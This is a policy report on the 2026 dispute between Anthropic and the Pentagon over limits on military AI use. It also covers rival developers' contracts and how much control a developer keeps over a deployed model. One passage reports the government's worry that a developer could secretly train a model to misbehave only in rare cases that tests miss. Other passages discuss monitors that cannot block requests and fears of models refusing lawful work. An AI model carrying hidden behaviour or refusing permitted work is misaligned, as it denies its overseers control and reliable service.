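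Anthropic may have had reasons that it did not stress in public. A source told Axios that some of its engineers were uneasy about working with the Pentagon, so some staff might have left if it had accepted. The company had also given up money for its policy views before. Amodei wrote that it had forgone several hundred million dollars by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The figure is the company's own, but that decision makes a refusal on principle easier to believe.

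Precedent mattered more once Hegseth had made his threats. If Anthropic had then given in, officials would have learned that threatening a designation works. On February 27 the company said that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position. It could have said this to protect its reputation, or simply because it thought the two uses were wrong. Its decision to sue is easier to connect with precedent, because if the designation went unchallenged, officials could use the same tactic in the next contract dispute. But Anthropic also had a large sum of money to protect by suing.

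### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument is that whoever decides how force is used should answer to the public. The president commands the armed forces, and voters can remove him. Congress can forbid a weapon or a surveillance program by law, and courts can enforce that law. Voters didn't elect Anthropic's executives and can't remove them if their judgment turns out badly. In his February 27 post, Hegseth wrote that the fate of the armed forces was for the commander-in-chief and the American people to decide, "not unelected tech executives". Michael made the same point as a customer, telling Fortune (2026) that a company can't sell AI to the Department of War and then not let it do "Department of War things".

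The limits also pose a practical difficulty. The official who spoke to Axios said there was a large gray area around both of them, and that the military could not negotiate each use with a supplier or risk having Claude unexpectedly block one. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans out of the loop and automate selecting and engaging targets. Navies have relied for decades on ships' guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, and these seem to fit that definition. A commander who wanted to use Claude in a similar defensive system would need to know in advance whether Anthropic would object.

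Armed forces also need tools they can plan around. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), the Pentagon argued in court that neither it nor its vendors could rely on a company that might "pull the plug" over its "ideological" views. It also feared that undisclosed guardrails reflecting the company's private view of morality could endanger troops and civilians, according to Lawfare. Anthropic replied that it has no control over a model once the military has it on a classified network. Even without technical access, though, a supplier can still cause trouble by accusing its customer of breaking the contract or declining to provide the next model.

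The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the Trump administration, has defended this view. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but argued that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical technology keeps control over lawful military uses. On this view, Anthropic may stop supplying the military, but it may not remain a supplier and keep a say in operations.

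In February the Pentagon was also negotiating with OpenAI, Google and xAI over classified work, and it insisted on "all lawful purposes" with each of them. An exception for Anthropic would have given all three a reason to ask for their own. An officer using several models might then have had to remember which company forbade what. Anthropic said that, to the best of its knowledge, its two exceptions had never affected a single government mission. The Pentagon could have believed this and still refused, because it was worried about other companies' exceptions that would follow.

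### The wish to set an example

None of these arguments required more than ending the contract. Hegseth went further. In his post announcing the designation, he called Anthropic's conduct "a textbook case of how not to do business" with the government. He published it before officials had made the formal findings the law requires. His ban on all commercial dealings between military contractors and Anthropic also covered business unrelated to defense. These actions support the California judge's finding that officials wanted to make a public example of the company.

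It is less clear what Hegseth wanted to deter. The judge thought the government mainly objected to Anthropic criticizing it in public. In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had risen partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government answered that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. The timing gives this some support, since Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei's public refusal and tied the threat to the contract terms. But newspapers had been covering the dispute since January, and Michael was still trying to reach a deal after the designation.

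If the government was punishing Anthropic's refusal, the lesson for other suppliers is to accept the clause, but if it was punishing the publicity, they might still be able to refuse in private.

### Is a private company a legitimate source of such limits?

Anthropic's simplest answer to the charge that it wanted a veto is that any business may decide what it sells. Amodei wrote that military decisions and the choice of contractors belong to the Pentagon, and he promised a smooth handover to another provider. Anthropic did not hold a veto over the Pentagon, because the Pentagon could drop it as a supplier at any time.

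In February, however, the Pentagon could not easily drop Anthropic. The same official who complained to Axios admitted that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because the other companies were "just behind" in specialized government applications. As long as the Pentagon depended on Claude, Anthropic's terms could constrain the military, whatever the company intended. But that dependence was temporary and partly the Pentagon's own doing. By mid-June the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models and said it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider", Fortune (2026) reported.

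Another defense of the company is that a use may be lawful only because Congress has not yet addressed it. The Pentagon's argument is strongest if the law reflects a choice by elected representatives. Amodei's point about purchased data is that Congress has not decided what the government may do with it when a model can analyze all of it at once. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, agreed that the law was not keeping up with the technology, but added that this did not give the Pentagon "a blank check". On this view, a company that refuses to help is not overruling Congress.

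One objection is that Congress should fill any gap in surveillance law. A company that fills it instead makes policy for people who had no say, and may fill other gaps in ways they dislike. Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion against Anthropic, raised this worry at the hearing in May. Courthouse News reported that he called Anthropic a "good corporate citizen" but questioned a company deciding what a commercial product can do, citing its restrictions on election denial and misinformation. People who support a company's limits on surveillance may object to its limits on political speech.

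The weapons limit is easier to defend because the maker of a product knows where it fails. An aircraft manufacturer tells the air force how fast its plane can safely fly, and this is not considered a veto. Katsas pressed Anthropic's lawyer on why the company could not build the weapons restriction into the model, and the lawyer said this was not currently possible. So Anthropic was relying on a promise from the Pentagon, which runs its own tests and accepts deadly risks as part of its work. The Pentagon could reasonably say that it should make the final judgment about reliability, but it was just as reasonable for Anthropic not to want its product used before that judgment was sound.

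The surveillance limit is harder for Anthropic to defend by appealing to its expertise, because it rests on a view about what governments should be allowed to do. The limit protects people outside the contract who would probably never learn that a model had examined their records. That is a good reason for someone to set a limit, and it justifies a company in refusing to take part, but it doesn't give the company authority to decide the matter for the country. As long as the government can buy from another company, Anthropic's refusal determines only what Anthropic will do.

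### What the refusal cost

The Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from subcontracting to the company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Civilian agencies moved even faster, and the Treasury, the State Department, the Department of Health and Human Services and many others began cutting off Claude within days of the president's post.

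Anthropic's business with private customers also suffered. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with fears or doubts about being associated with it.

Investors had reason to worry about Hegseth's wording. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) pointed out that Nvidia does business with the military and also sells Anthropic the chips it needs to survive. Taken literally, the February 27 post would have forced Nvidia to choose between them. The formal letter did not go that far, but investors had to wait several days to find out.

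Anthropic told the court that if all the measures stood, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. It put the total loss for 2026 at "multiple billions of dollars". These are a litigant's own estimates, and the outcome they describe happened only in part, because the California court blocked the measures challenged there on March 26.

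Anthropic's sales kept growing. The number of customers spending at least $1 million a year rose from 500 at the end of February to more than 1,000 in early April, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. The court gave little weight to growth after its March 26 order because the measures against Anthropic no longer applied, but most of the period between the two counts came before the order, while they were still in force. Anthropic's chief commercial officer said some customers respected that the company "demonstrates its principles", according to the Miami Herald. Demand for the product probably contributed more to the growth, and sales might have grown faster without the dispute. Still, the early losses were much smaller than the company had feared.

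Anthropic's loss of the military as a customer has lasted longer. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon expected in September to have all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. Owen Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown University, had warned before the deadline that Anthropic had limited bargaining power and could lose influence over how the military adopts AI. Klepper and colleagues compared the dispute with Project Maven, a Pentagon drone surveillance program. Google left the program several years ago after protests by tech workers, and the Pentagon's reliance on drone surveillance has only grown since.

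## Why did other developers accept the terms Anthropic refused?

Three of Anthropic's competitors agreed to let the Pentagon use their models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. xAI signed before Hegseth's ultimatum, OpenAI on the evening he announced the designation, and Google two months later. OpenAI and Google say they share Anthropic's objections to mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but accepted much weaker contract wording.

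### The agreements

On February 23 a defense official confirmed that xAI had accepted "all lawful use" of its model Grok in classified systems, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). It was unclear whether Grok could fully replace Claude. The Pentagon was also speeding up talks with Google and OpenAI, though one source said OpenAI was "not close to getting a deal".

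OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a deal with the Pentagon late on Friday, February 27, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026). *A Tale of Three Contracts* (2026), by the blogger thezvi, draws partly on private sources and dates the start of negotiations to Wednesday, February 25, the day after the ultimatum. OpenAI published part of the contract on February 28 and an amendment on March 2.

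Google amended its existing Pentagon contract on April 27 to allow classified use of its Gemini models for "any lawful government purpose". On May 1 the Pentagon listed eight suppliers for its classified networks in *Classified Networks AI Agreements*: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which now includes xAI), Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the startup Reflection. The announcement describes the agreements' purpose only as "lawful operational use".

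In a July letter to Hegseth, the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had given Congress almost no details of these contracts. She asked whether all eight had the same wording, and whether any company had received narrower terms that the Pentagon had not offered Anthropic.

A lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act later produced more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that one version of OpenAI's contract had a clause seeking a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this version was a draft, that it rejected the clause, and that the signed contract leaves it out. But the lawsuit had sought only final contracts, and a government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the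 confirmation hours later. Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon proposed the clause.

### How the limits compare

*Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The contract first allows all lawful purposes, then sets limits, most of which refer to existing law or Pentagon policy.

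Under the weapons clause, the military will not use the system to independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The main policy is Directive 3000.09, which the contract cites for its testing requirements. As Warren points out in her letter, the directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. The clause therefore adds little to the Pentagon's existing rules. Anthropic wanted a prohibition that would last until the models were reliable enough, regardless of those rules. According to thezvi, Anthropic's lawyers had objected to a Pentagon draft that promised human oversight and the ability to shut the system down "as appropriate", because the Pentagon would decide what was appropriate.

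OpenAI also relies on keeping its models in the cloud, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. Anthropic reportedly saw little value in this restriction because it expected such models to run in the cloud anyway. The restriction prevents a drone that has lost its connection from using OpenAI's models, but a model in a data center could still choose the target for a connected drone.

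The February contract's surveillance terms cited the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, along with intelligence laws and an executive order. They prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities". These terms did not address Amodei's objection that the government can legally buy Americans' data and have a model analyze it.

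The March 2 amendment to OpenAI's agreement prohibits deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of Americans, including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. According to thezvi, the Pentagon had insisted in its last talks with Anthropic on being able to analyze large amounts of third-party data about Americans. If that is right, the Pentagon gave OpenAI much of what it had refused Anthropic within days.

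The amendment still has gaps. Brad Carson, a former Pentagon official quoted by thezvi, thought it went beyond current law if both sides acted in good faith. But he imagined that a hostile government lawyer could argue that "surveillance" in intelligence law means intercepting communications, so searching purchased records doesn't count. The lawyer could also argue that a single query about who visited a certain mosque and then booked a trip isn't "tracking" or "monitoring", because both words suggest something that continues over time. The amendment also covers only intentional surveillance, but Anthropic had worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

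The limit on automated decisions applies only where existing rules already require a human to approve the decision.

OpenAI says its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stand today, so the government could not widen the permitted uses by changing those rules. The published text supports this best for the weapons directive, which it cites by date. It gives no date for the surveillance rules, and thezvi reports that almost all the legal opinions he saw rejected OpenAI's reading.

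OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government breaks the terms, "as with any contract". But it would first have to discover the violation, and ending the contract would mean losing the business. After February, it would also have reason to fear a designation of its own.

Google's limits are weaker still. Under its contract, the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" either mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons unless humans have appropriate oversight and control, The Next Web reported. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said this wording has no legal weight, so ignoring it would not breach the contract, according to The Decoder. Google also has no right under the contract to "control or veto" lawful government decisions about operations.

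| Subject | What Anthropic sought | OpenAI after March 2 | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, including analysis of purchased data | No deliberate surveillance, tracking or monitoring, including with purchased data | "Should not be used for" mass surveillance without appropriate oversight |
| Autonomous weapons | None until models are reliable enough | None where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | "Should not be used for" them without appropriate oversight |
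| High-stakes automated decisions | No separate limit | None where existing rules require human approval | No limit reported |
| Safeguards | Still under negotiation | OpenAI says it keeps full discretion | Google adjusts them at the government's request |

Bullock cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract, and that the unpublished parts might undermine these assurances. xAI's limits, if it has any, are not public.

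### Why OpenAI thought its approach was better

OpenAI said other developers had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies, which it argued are only promises by the customer. It said its own approach lets it check what the customer does. It runs the safeguards on the cloud service, can update the filters, and has engineers with security clearances working alongside the military.

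thezvi disputed the contrast with Anthropic, saying that Claude Gov also had refusal training, filters and Anthropic engineers on hand. But the California court later found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limits on military use, which supports OpenAI on the point that matters most here.

OpenAI's approach works only if the Pentagon accepts the model's refusals. According to thezvi, both sides in the Anthropic talks believed that an "all lawful use" clause would bar a developer from designing safeguards to block lawful requests. If so, OpenAI's contract would determine what its technical controls could block. The March amendment helps because it excludes at least some lawful surveillance from the permitted uses, which gives OpenAI grounds to block it.

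The company also said it signed because the military needs strong AI as potential adversaries adopt it, and because it wanted to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and AI developers. It told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk, and asked officials to offer every developer the same terms. Altman later apologized for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic". Signing that night showed that the Pentagon could replace Anthropic, whatever Altman intended.

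### Why the developers did not refuse together

Suppose two developers both want limits on military use, and the Pentagon will agree to limits only if both refuse its terms. With invented numbers, each earns 3 if both refuse and 2 if both accept. If only one accepts, it gets all the business and earns 4, while the other earns nothing. Each earns more by accepting, whatever the other does, so both accept and earn 2, although each would have earned 3 if both had refused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

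The result changes if accepting alone also angers customers and staff. If this backlash lowers the company's payoff by 2, accepting alone leaves it with 2, less than the 3 from a joint refusal. Each company would then refuse if it trusted the other to do the same. OpenAI may have been in this position. Its deal led to customer boycotts, dissent among employees and at least one senior resignation, but only after it had signed.

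The more rivals a company has, the harder it is to trust that all of them will refuse. If each rival has an 80 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others, three rivals will all refuse about 51 percent of the time and eight rivals about 17 percent. In February a complete refusal was impossible because xAI had already accepted. Still, if OpenAI and Google had refused, the Pentagon would have had only Grok to replace Claude. That might have won Anthropic some time and perhaps better terms. Once OpenAI signed, Anthropic's refusal could do little to change what the Pentagon asked of others, and in that situation the earlier inequality favors complying.

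Antitrust law made it harder for the companies to build trust. According to thezvi, OpenAI felt that the law barred it from consulting Anthropic about terms, so the two never discussed them. The worry was reasonable, because US law forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade, and a joint refusal to deal with a customer can be one. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had together stopped taking court-appointed cases until the city raised their pay, although they were free to lobby for the raise.

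AI developers could argue that they wanted limits on harmful uses, not more money, and a court might be more lenient with them. Few companies would want to test that argument during a dispute with the government. They could still announce their own limits separately or jointly ask Congress for a law. OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's limits before it signed, but a public statement does not commit a company to turning down a contract.

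The Pentagon had good reasons to want several suppliers. Michael told reporters in September that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the leading model changes so often, Vincent reported. Having several suppliers also weakens each one's bargaining position. Warren quoted a *New York Times* report that officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to drop its objections. By September, about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models, so the next developer to object will be easier to replace than Anthropic was in February.

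OpenAI's better terms did not become the standard. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer the February terms to everyone, and said it hoped the March additions would help other developers reach agreements. But Google's contract, signed eight weeks later, lacks even OpenAI's guarantee on surveillance, according to Bullock. It is not publicly known whether Google asked for one.

### Google and Project Maven

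Google's withdrawal from Project Maven in 2018 began with staff protests. The program used AI to analyze drone footage to help choose targets. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the company's involvement, and several resigned. Management first defended the contract and then decided not to renew it (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Google then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms.

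The decision changed Google's behavior for several years, but it did not stop Maven. Palantir's Maven system ran on Claude until the Pentagon replaced Claude, and Maven's users now work with ChatGPT and Grok. Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its website in February 2025.

When news of Google's classified deal leaked in April 2026, close to 600 employees signed a letter against it. Google went ahead with it and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened tech workers. She also said that after the 2018 dispute over Maven, Google shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organize.

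In 2026, Google could also say that its competitors had already signed, and point to what had happened to Anthropic. These practical precedents were only two months old. A researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, feared that Google's contract would set another. He told Nolan that today's language models are too large and slow to run inside a drone, but that permissive terms agreed for them would be hard to tighten for more capable systems.

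Google still chooses which weapons projects to join. In February it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, Tom's Hardware reported. But it has given up most of its say over how the military uses Gemini.

Staff and customers had more influence at OpenAI, where the backlash came before the March amendment. They probably helped improve the deal, though they did not prevent it.

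### The law firms that settled and the law firms that sued

American law firms faced a similar choice in 2025, when President Trump signed executive orders against firms associated with his political rivals. The orders sought to remove lawyers' security clearances, restrict their access to federal buildings and cancel the firms' government contracts, according to States United's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The orders also sought to make government contractors disclose whether they had hired the firms, which pressured the firms' other clients much as the designation pressured Anthropic's.

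Nine law firms made deals with the White House. Some, including Paul Weiss, promised tens of millions of dollars in free legal work for causes Trump supports, according to latestnewstodays' *Trump administration drops effort against law firms*. It is unclear how much of this work they have done.

Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued instead, and all four won in district court. In WilmerHale's case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) struck down the order "in its entirety as unconstitutional". The government told the D.C. Circuit on March 2, 2026, that it would drop its appeals, then changed its mind. A panel heard the appeals on May 14. One lawyer following the case thought the government's best hope was to revive the parts of the orders that revoked security clearances, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push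 to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders*. The orders remain void unless a higher court reverses the rulings.

In July 2026 the Justice Department subpoenaed all nine law firms that had settled, seeking their communications with Boris Epshteyn, the president's personal lawyer, who had negotiated the deals. Masnick (2026), in *To Dodge A Fight With Trump, Law Firms Cut Deals*, took this as proof that giving in to a bully only leads to more demands. But the department sent the same subpoenas to the four firms that had sued, so settling does not seem to have caused the new demand. Better support for his view is that some of the nine reportedly feared that resisting the subpoenas would bring an executive order, the threat that had led them to settle.

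The law firms' experience is more useful for explaining why Anthropic sued than why its competitors signed. The government was punishing the firms for their clients and views, whereas OpenAI, Google and xAI were selling a service on terms that a customer may ask for. The developers also earned money from their agreements, while the firms promised free work.

An AI developer that signed gave the Pentagon a substitute for Claude, while a law firm that settled did not weaken the legal case of one that sued. Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Targeted Law Firms Fight DOJ Bid to Revive Orders* (2026) reported that WilmerHale and Jenner & Block even cited Paul Weiss's deal in their appeal briefs. The firms that sued could also win back everything the orders had taken from them, whereas a court can lift the penalties on Anthropic but cannot make the Pentagon buy Claude on Anthropic's terms.

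## What control does a company keep once the government has the model?

A contract can forbid a use, but the model will still answer the prompt unless something technical stops it. How much a developer can do to prevent that use depends on where the model runs and who operates it. Anthropic could do almost nothing to a model after delivering it to the classified networks at the center of the Pentagon dispute.

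### Six layers of control

A developer can influence a model by training it, running safeguards that check requests as they arrive, setting the usage policy, hosting it, replacing it with newer versions, and ceasing to provide it. A company that runs the model for customers on its own servers can do all six.

Government customers often use other arrangements, such as government clouds and classified networks. A government cloud is a set of servers that a commercial provider runs to government security standards. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can use, approved Claude for cloud work up to the highest security levels for unclassified information. A classified network is separate from the public internet and open only to people with security clearances.

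| Layer | Developer's own servers | Government cloud | Classified network (Claude Gov) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer | Developer | Developer, until delivery |
| Real-time safeguards | Developer, which can block requests | Whoever operates the service | Monitoring only, and Anthropic cannot see the results |
| Usage policy | Developer writes it and can look for breaches | The contract sets it, and the operator can look for breaches | The contract sets it, and Anthropic cannot look for breaches |
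| Hosting | Developer | Cloud provider | The Pentagon or its contractors |
| Updates | Developer, at any time | Developer offers a new model, and the contract may give the customer time to test it | Developer offers a new model, and the Pentagon decides whether to install it |
| Ending service | Developer, at once | Whoever operates the service, within the contract | The Pentagon, though Anthropic can withhold later models |

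A developer's control varies most when the model is in a government cloud. A developer that runs the service there keeps nearly as much control as on its own servers, but if a contractor runs it, the developer may have little more than Anthropic has with Claude Gov. Classification alone doesn't determine how much control the developer keeps, since OpenAI says it still runs and updates its own filters in the Pentagon's classified cloud.

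Training is the only layer of control that goes wherever the model goes, because refusals learned in training are part of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. But training is a poor way to enforce limits like Anthropic's. The model has only the prompt and any accompanying documents to work from, and these usually don't show whether a file of phone locations was obtained with a warrant or bought from a data broker, or whether an officer will review the target the model picks.

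Of a company's controls, the power to end service varies most between settings. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer in June, but it could not have switched off a copy of Claude Gov on a classified network.

### How Claude Gov works

The Pentagon has used Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners since March 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described this arrangement in detail, relying on sworn statements that the government did not rebut.

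Anthropic trains a model and hands it to the Pentagon or to one of its main contractors. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers then test it with prompts that imitate real tasks, comparing its answers with a baseline and with what people would say. Anthropic responds to their feedback but doesn't run or supervise the tests. Nobody uses the model in operations until it has passed.

Once the government has the model, the model does not change on its own, and Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or read users' prompts. Anthropic also cannot patch it like ordinary software. To change its behavior, the company has to train a complete replacement, which goes through the same tests as the original.

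Claude Gov's monitoring system records risk scores but cannot block a request, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. They might help an investigator inside the government, if anyone there looks at them.

The remaining control is the usage policy. The partners running the platforms agreed to it, so if the Pentagon broke it, Anthropic might have had to start by complaining to a business partner.

### The "kill switch" dispute

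In his memorandum on the designation, Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt the military had crossed its red lines. He also worried about "drift", in which the model would get worse as Anthropic fed it new data. He described Claude as a "black box controlled by a hostile party".

Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it has no "kill switch" for a model the Pentagon has deployed and cannot see how the Pentagon uses it, according to Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings*. In the California case, the government produced no evidence that Anthropic could interfere during an operation, and by the summer it had stopped making that argument. The worry about drift is also unfounded, because Anthropic cannot access the deployed model to feed it new data.

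The government's lawyers then turned to the next version of the model. They argued that, whatever the contract allowed, Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance" to suit its own moral and policy judgments.

A company may keep some control because it shapes the model through training, and no one can yet read a model's weights and list everything it will do. Tests mostly catch the problems that testers think to look for, so a model built to fail only in rare circumstances might pass them. But the Pentagon decides whether to install a new version and can keep the old one while it investigates. It audited the Anthropic technology it already had for malicious or accidental tampering and did not claim to have found any.

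The same worry applies to every supplier. The government conceded that Claude itself is no riskier than any other opaque AI model. That left its distrust of Anthropic, and the courts have disagreed about how much that distrust can justify.

A developer is much more likely to shape the next version openly. It might train a model that refuses more requests, much as the commercial version of Claude refused some of the CDC's prompts. The Pentagon would probably notice such refusals in testing and reject the model. The developer's real power is therefore to decide what it offers next. That power can matter a great deal when models quickly become outdated, but it takes months to have an effect and cannot stop an operation already under way.

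### What a usage policy achieves when the developer cannot see breaches

Someone thinking of breaking a rule for selfish reasons will compare the benefit with the expected penalty. If a breach is worth 10 to an official and the penalty if discovered is 50, the rule deters the official only if the chance of discovery is above 20 percent. Anthropic's own chance of discovering a breach on a classified network is close to zero.

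A company would have to rely on other people, such as a partner's employee, a journalist or a government inspector, to learn how the government was using its model. If the official who spoke to Axios about the Maduro raid was right, an Anthropic executive had to ask Palantir whether the military had used Claude. Anthropic's offer in December to consider exceptions to its limits also depended on the Pentagon choosing to call. Anthropic could not see the military's missions when it said that, to the best of its knowledge, its two limits had never affected one.

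Even if a developer discovers a breach, its remedies are weak. US law generally lets a contractor sue the federal government for money but not for an order to perform the contract. Anthropic would also find it hard to put a dollar figure on its own losses from mass surveillance, because most of the harm falls on people who aren't parties to the contract.

The policy still has some value. The Pentagon spent months trying to remove two limits that Anthropic could not enforce, and complained that their gray areas would force it to negotiate individual uses. It would have had less reason to object if it had planned to ignore the limits. Some of its resistance was about principle and about what other vendors might ask for, but the Pentagon seems to have expected its own people to follow the contract.

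A written limit gives an agency's lawyers something to cite and gives an officer who dislikes an order a reason to question it. It also makes a breach easier to recognize if the facts come out later. A usage policy therefore works best against careless or gradual misuse by officials who mean to keep their promises, and offers little protection against a secret program whose leaders have decided to break them.

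### The new federal contract terms

Hegseth's "any lawful use" clause removes even this protection, except where existing law provides it. Rosen notes in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, a commentary for the University of Oxford, that Hegseth's January memorandum gave the Pentagon 180 days, until early July, to put the clause into all its contracts. In the memorandum, Hegseth also told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning models whose goals do not fully match their users' goals.

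In March, GSA proposed similar terms for its own contracts. The draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an "irrevocable, royalty-free, non-exclusive license" to use a vendor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". The license would have lasted only as long as the contract, but the vendor could not have revoked it during that time, even if it thought the government was misusing the model.

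The system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's discretionary policies. This requirement would have affected filters and other guardrails that act while the model is answering, according to Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). But vendors would not have had to retrain their models or change the weights, so refusals learned in training could have stayed. The rule would have been hard to enforce because users often can't tell whether a refusal came from a guardrail or from training.

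The draft took priority over any conflicting vendor policy unless the agency and the vendor agreed on different license terms for a particular order.

After strong objections from industry, GSA published a milder draft in June. The new license covered only the purposes and scope of work in each contract, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains. The vendor kept ownership of the model and did not have to disclose its weights.

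GSA issued the final clause at the end of September. It took effect on October 19 as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its own buying rules before completing a formal rulemaking. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause is policy until GSA withdraws it or adopts a permanent rule, and that contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. Will's account of the changes since June doesn't mention a return of the broad license, so the narrower one probably survived.

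GSA's final AI contract clause still overrides a vendor's terms of service wherever the two conflict, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). It may not often override a vendor's limits on use, because it is mainly about protecting government data.

Data protection terms can also make it harder for a developer to enforce its usage policy. The March draft demanded "eyes off" handling, under which a vendor's staff could look at government data only when strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident. The final clause protects "government usage context", which includes records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works. A developer's log of suspicious government requests would be such a record. Agencies have good reasons to keep these records private, but the more strictly they do so,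 the more a model on the developer's own servers resembles Claude Gov.

If the vendor makes a material change that weakens the model's guardrails or makes its answers less truthful, it must tell the government within seven days.

The final clause also gives the government some influence over training. Vendors must use "reasonable efforts" to design and train their models to put accuracy and objectivity first, and the government may test them for "unsolicited ideological content". Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’* that Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, said she did not know exactly what that phrase means. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thought the terms still gave an official a little room to "force the hand of a vendor", but much less than the earlier drafts.

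### Buying models that can be replaced

The government can also reduce its dependence on a developer by making models easy to swap. GSA's March draft required open data formats and standard interfaces, and it prohibited technology that would tie an agency to one vendor. It also required vendors to make a reasonable effort to let agencies use a new model alongside the old one before the switch, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor one. The draft let agencies run their own automated tests and keep the questions secret.

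The final clause keeps the access to successor models and the right to run tests, according to a blog post, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026). The post recommends the same structure to private buyers. Zava argues that notice of a model's retirement is of limited use without time to test its replacement. Models respond differently to the same prompt, so an agency that switches has to check its work again.

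Pricing terms can also make it easier for an agency to leave. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that GSA expanded the agreement in late October, a month after the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's § 4713 designation. The expanded agreement gives agencies a 40 percent discount with no minimum purchase, so an agency that has not committed to buying anything can stop whenever it likes.

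The events of February and March showed that some agencies can stop using a model much more easily than others. The Treasury removed Claude from its systems within about a week of the president's order. The Pentagon, which had built Claude into classified work, gave its offices 180 days.

A developer has less bargaining power when the government can easily replace its model, but the government may also be less likely to compel the developer to supply it. Hegseth's threat to compel supply under the Defense Production Act made sense only because Claude was hard to replace. If officials can switch to another model in a week, they have little reason to compel anyone, though they might still punish a company as an example to others.

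### Are contracts the wrong place for these limits?

Rosen argues that contracts cannot replace public rules. Companies tried to set limits through usage policies because the law has gaps, and she thinks the dispute showed how weak that approach is. OpenAI negotiated its safeguards hurriedly and in private, with no role for Congress. Neither OpenAI's limits nor Anthropic's protect people outside the United States from mass surveillance. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons isn't a secure alternative, because the department can rewrite its own internal policy.

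Claude Gov adds a practical reason to agree with her. A court or an inspector general can demand records from a classified program, but Anthropic cannot. A public rule overseen by an inspector general would therefore be easier to enforce than the same rule in a usage policy.

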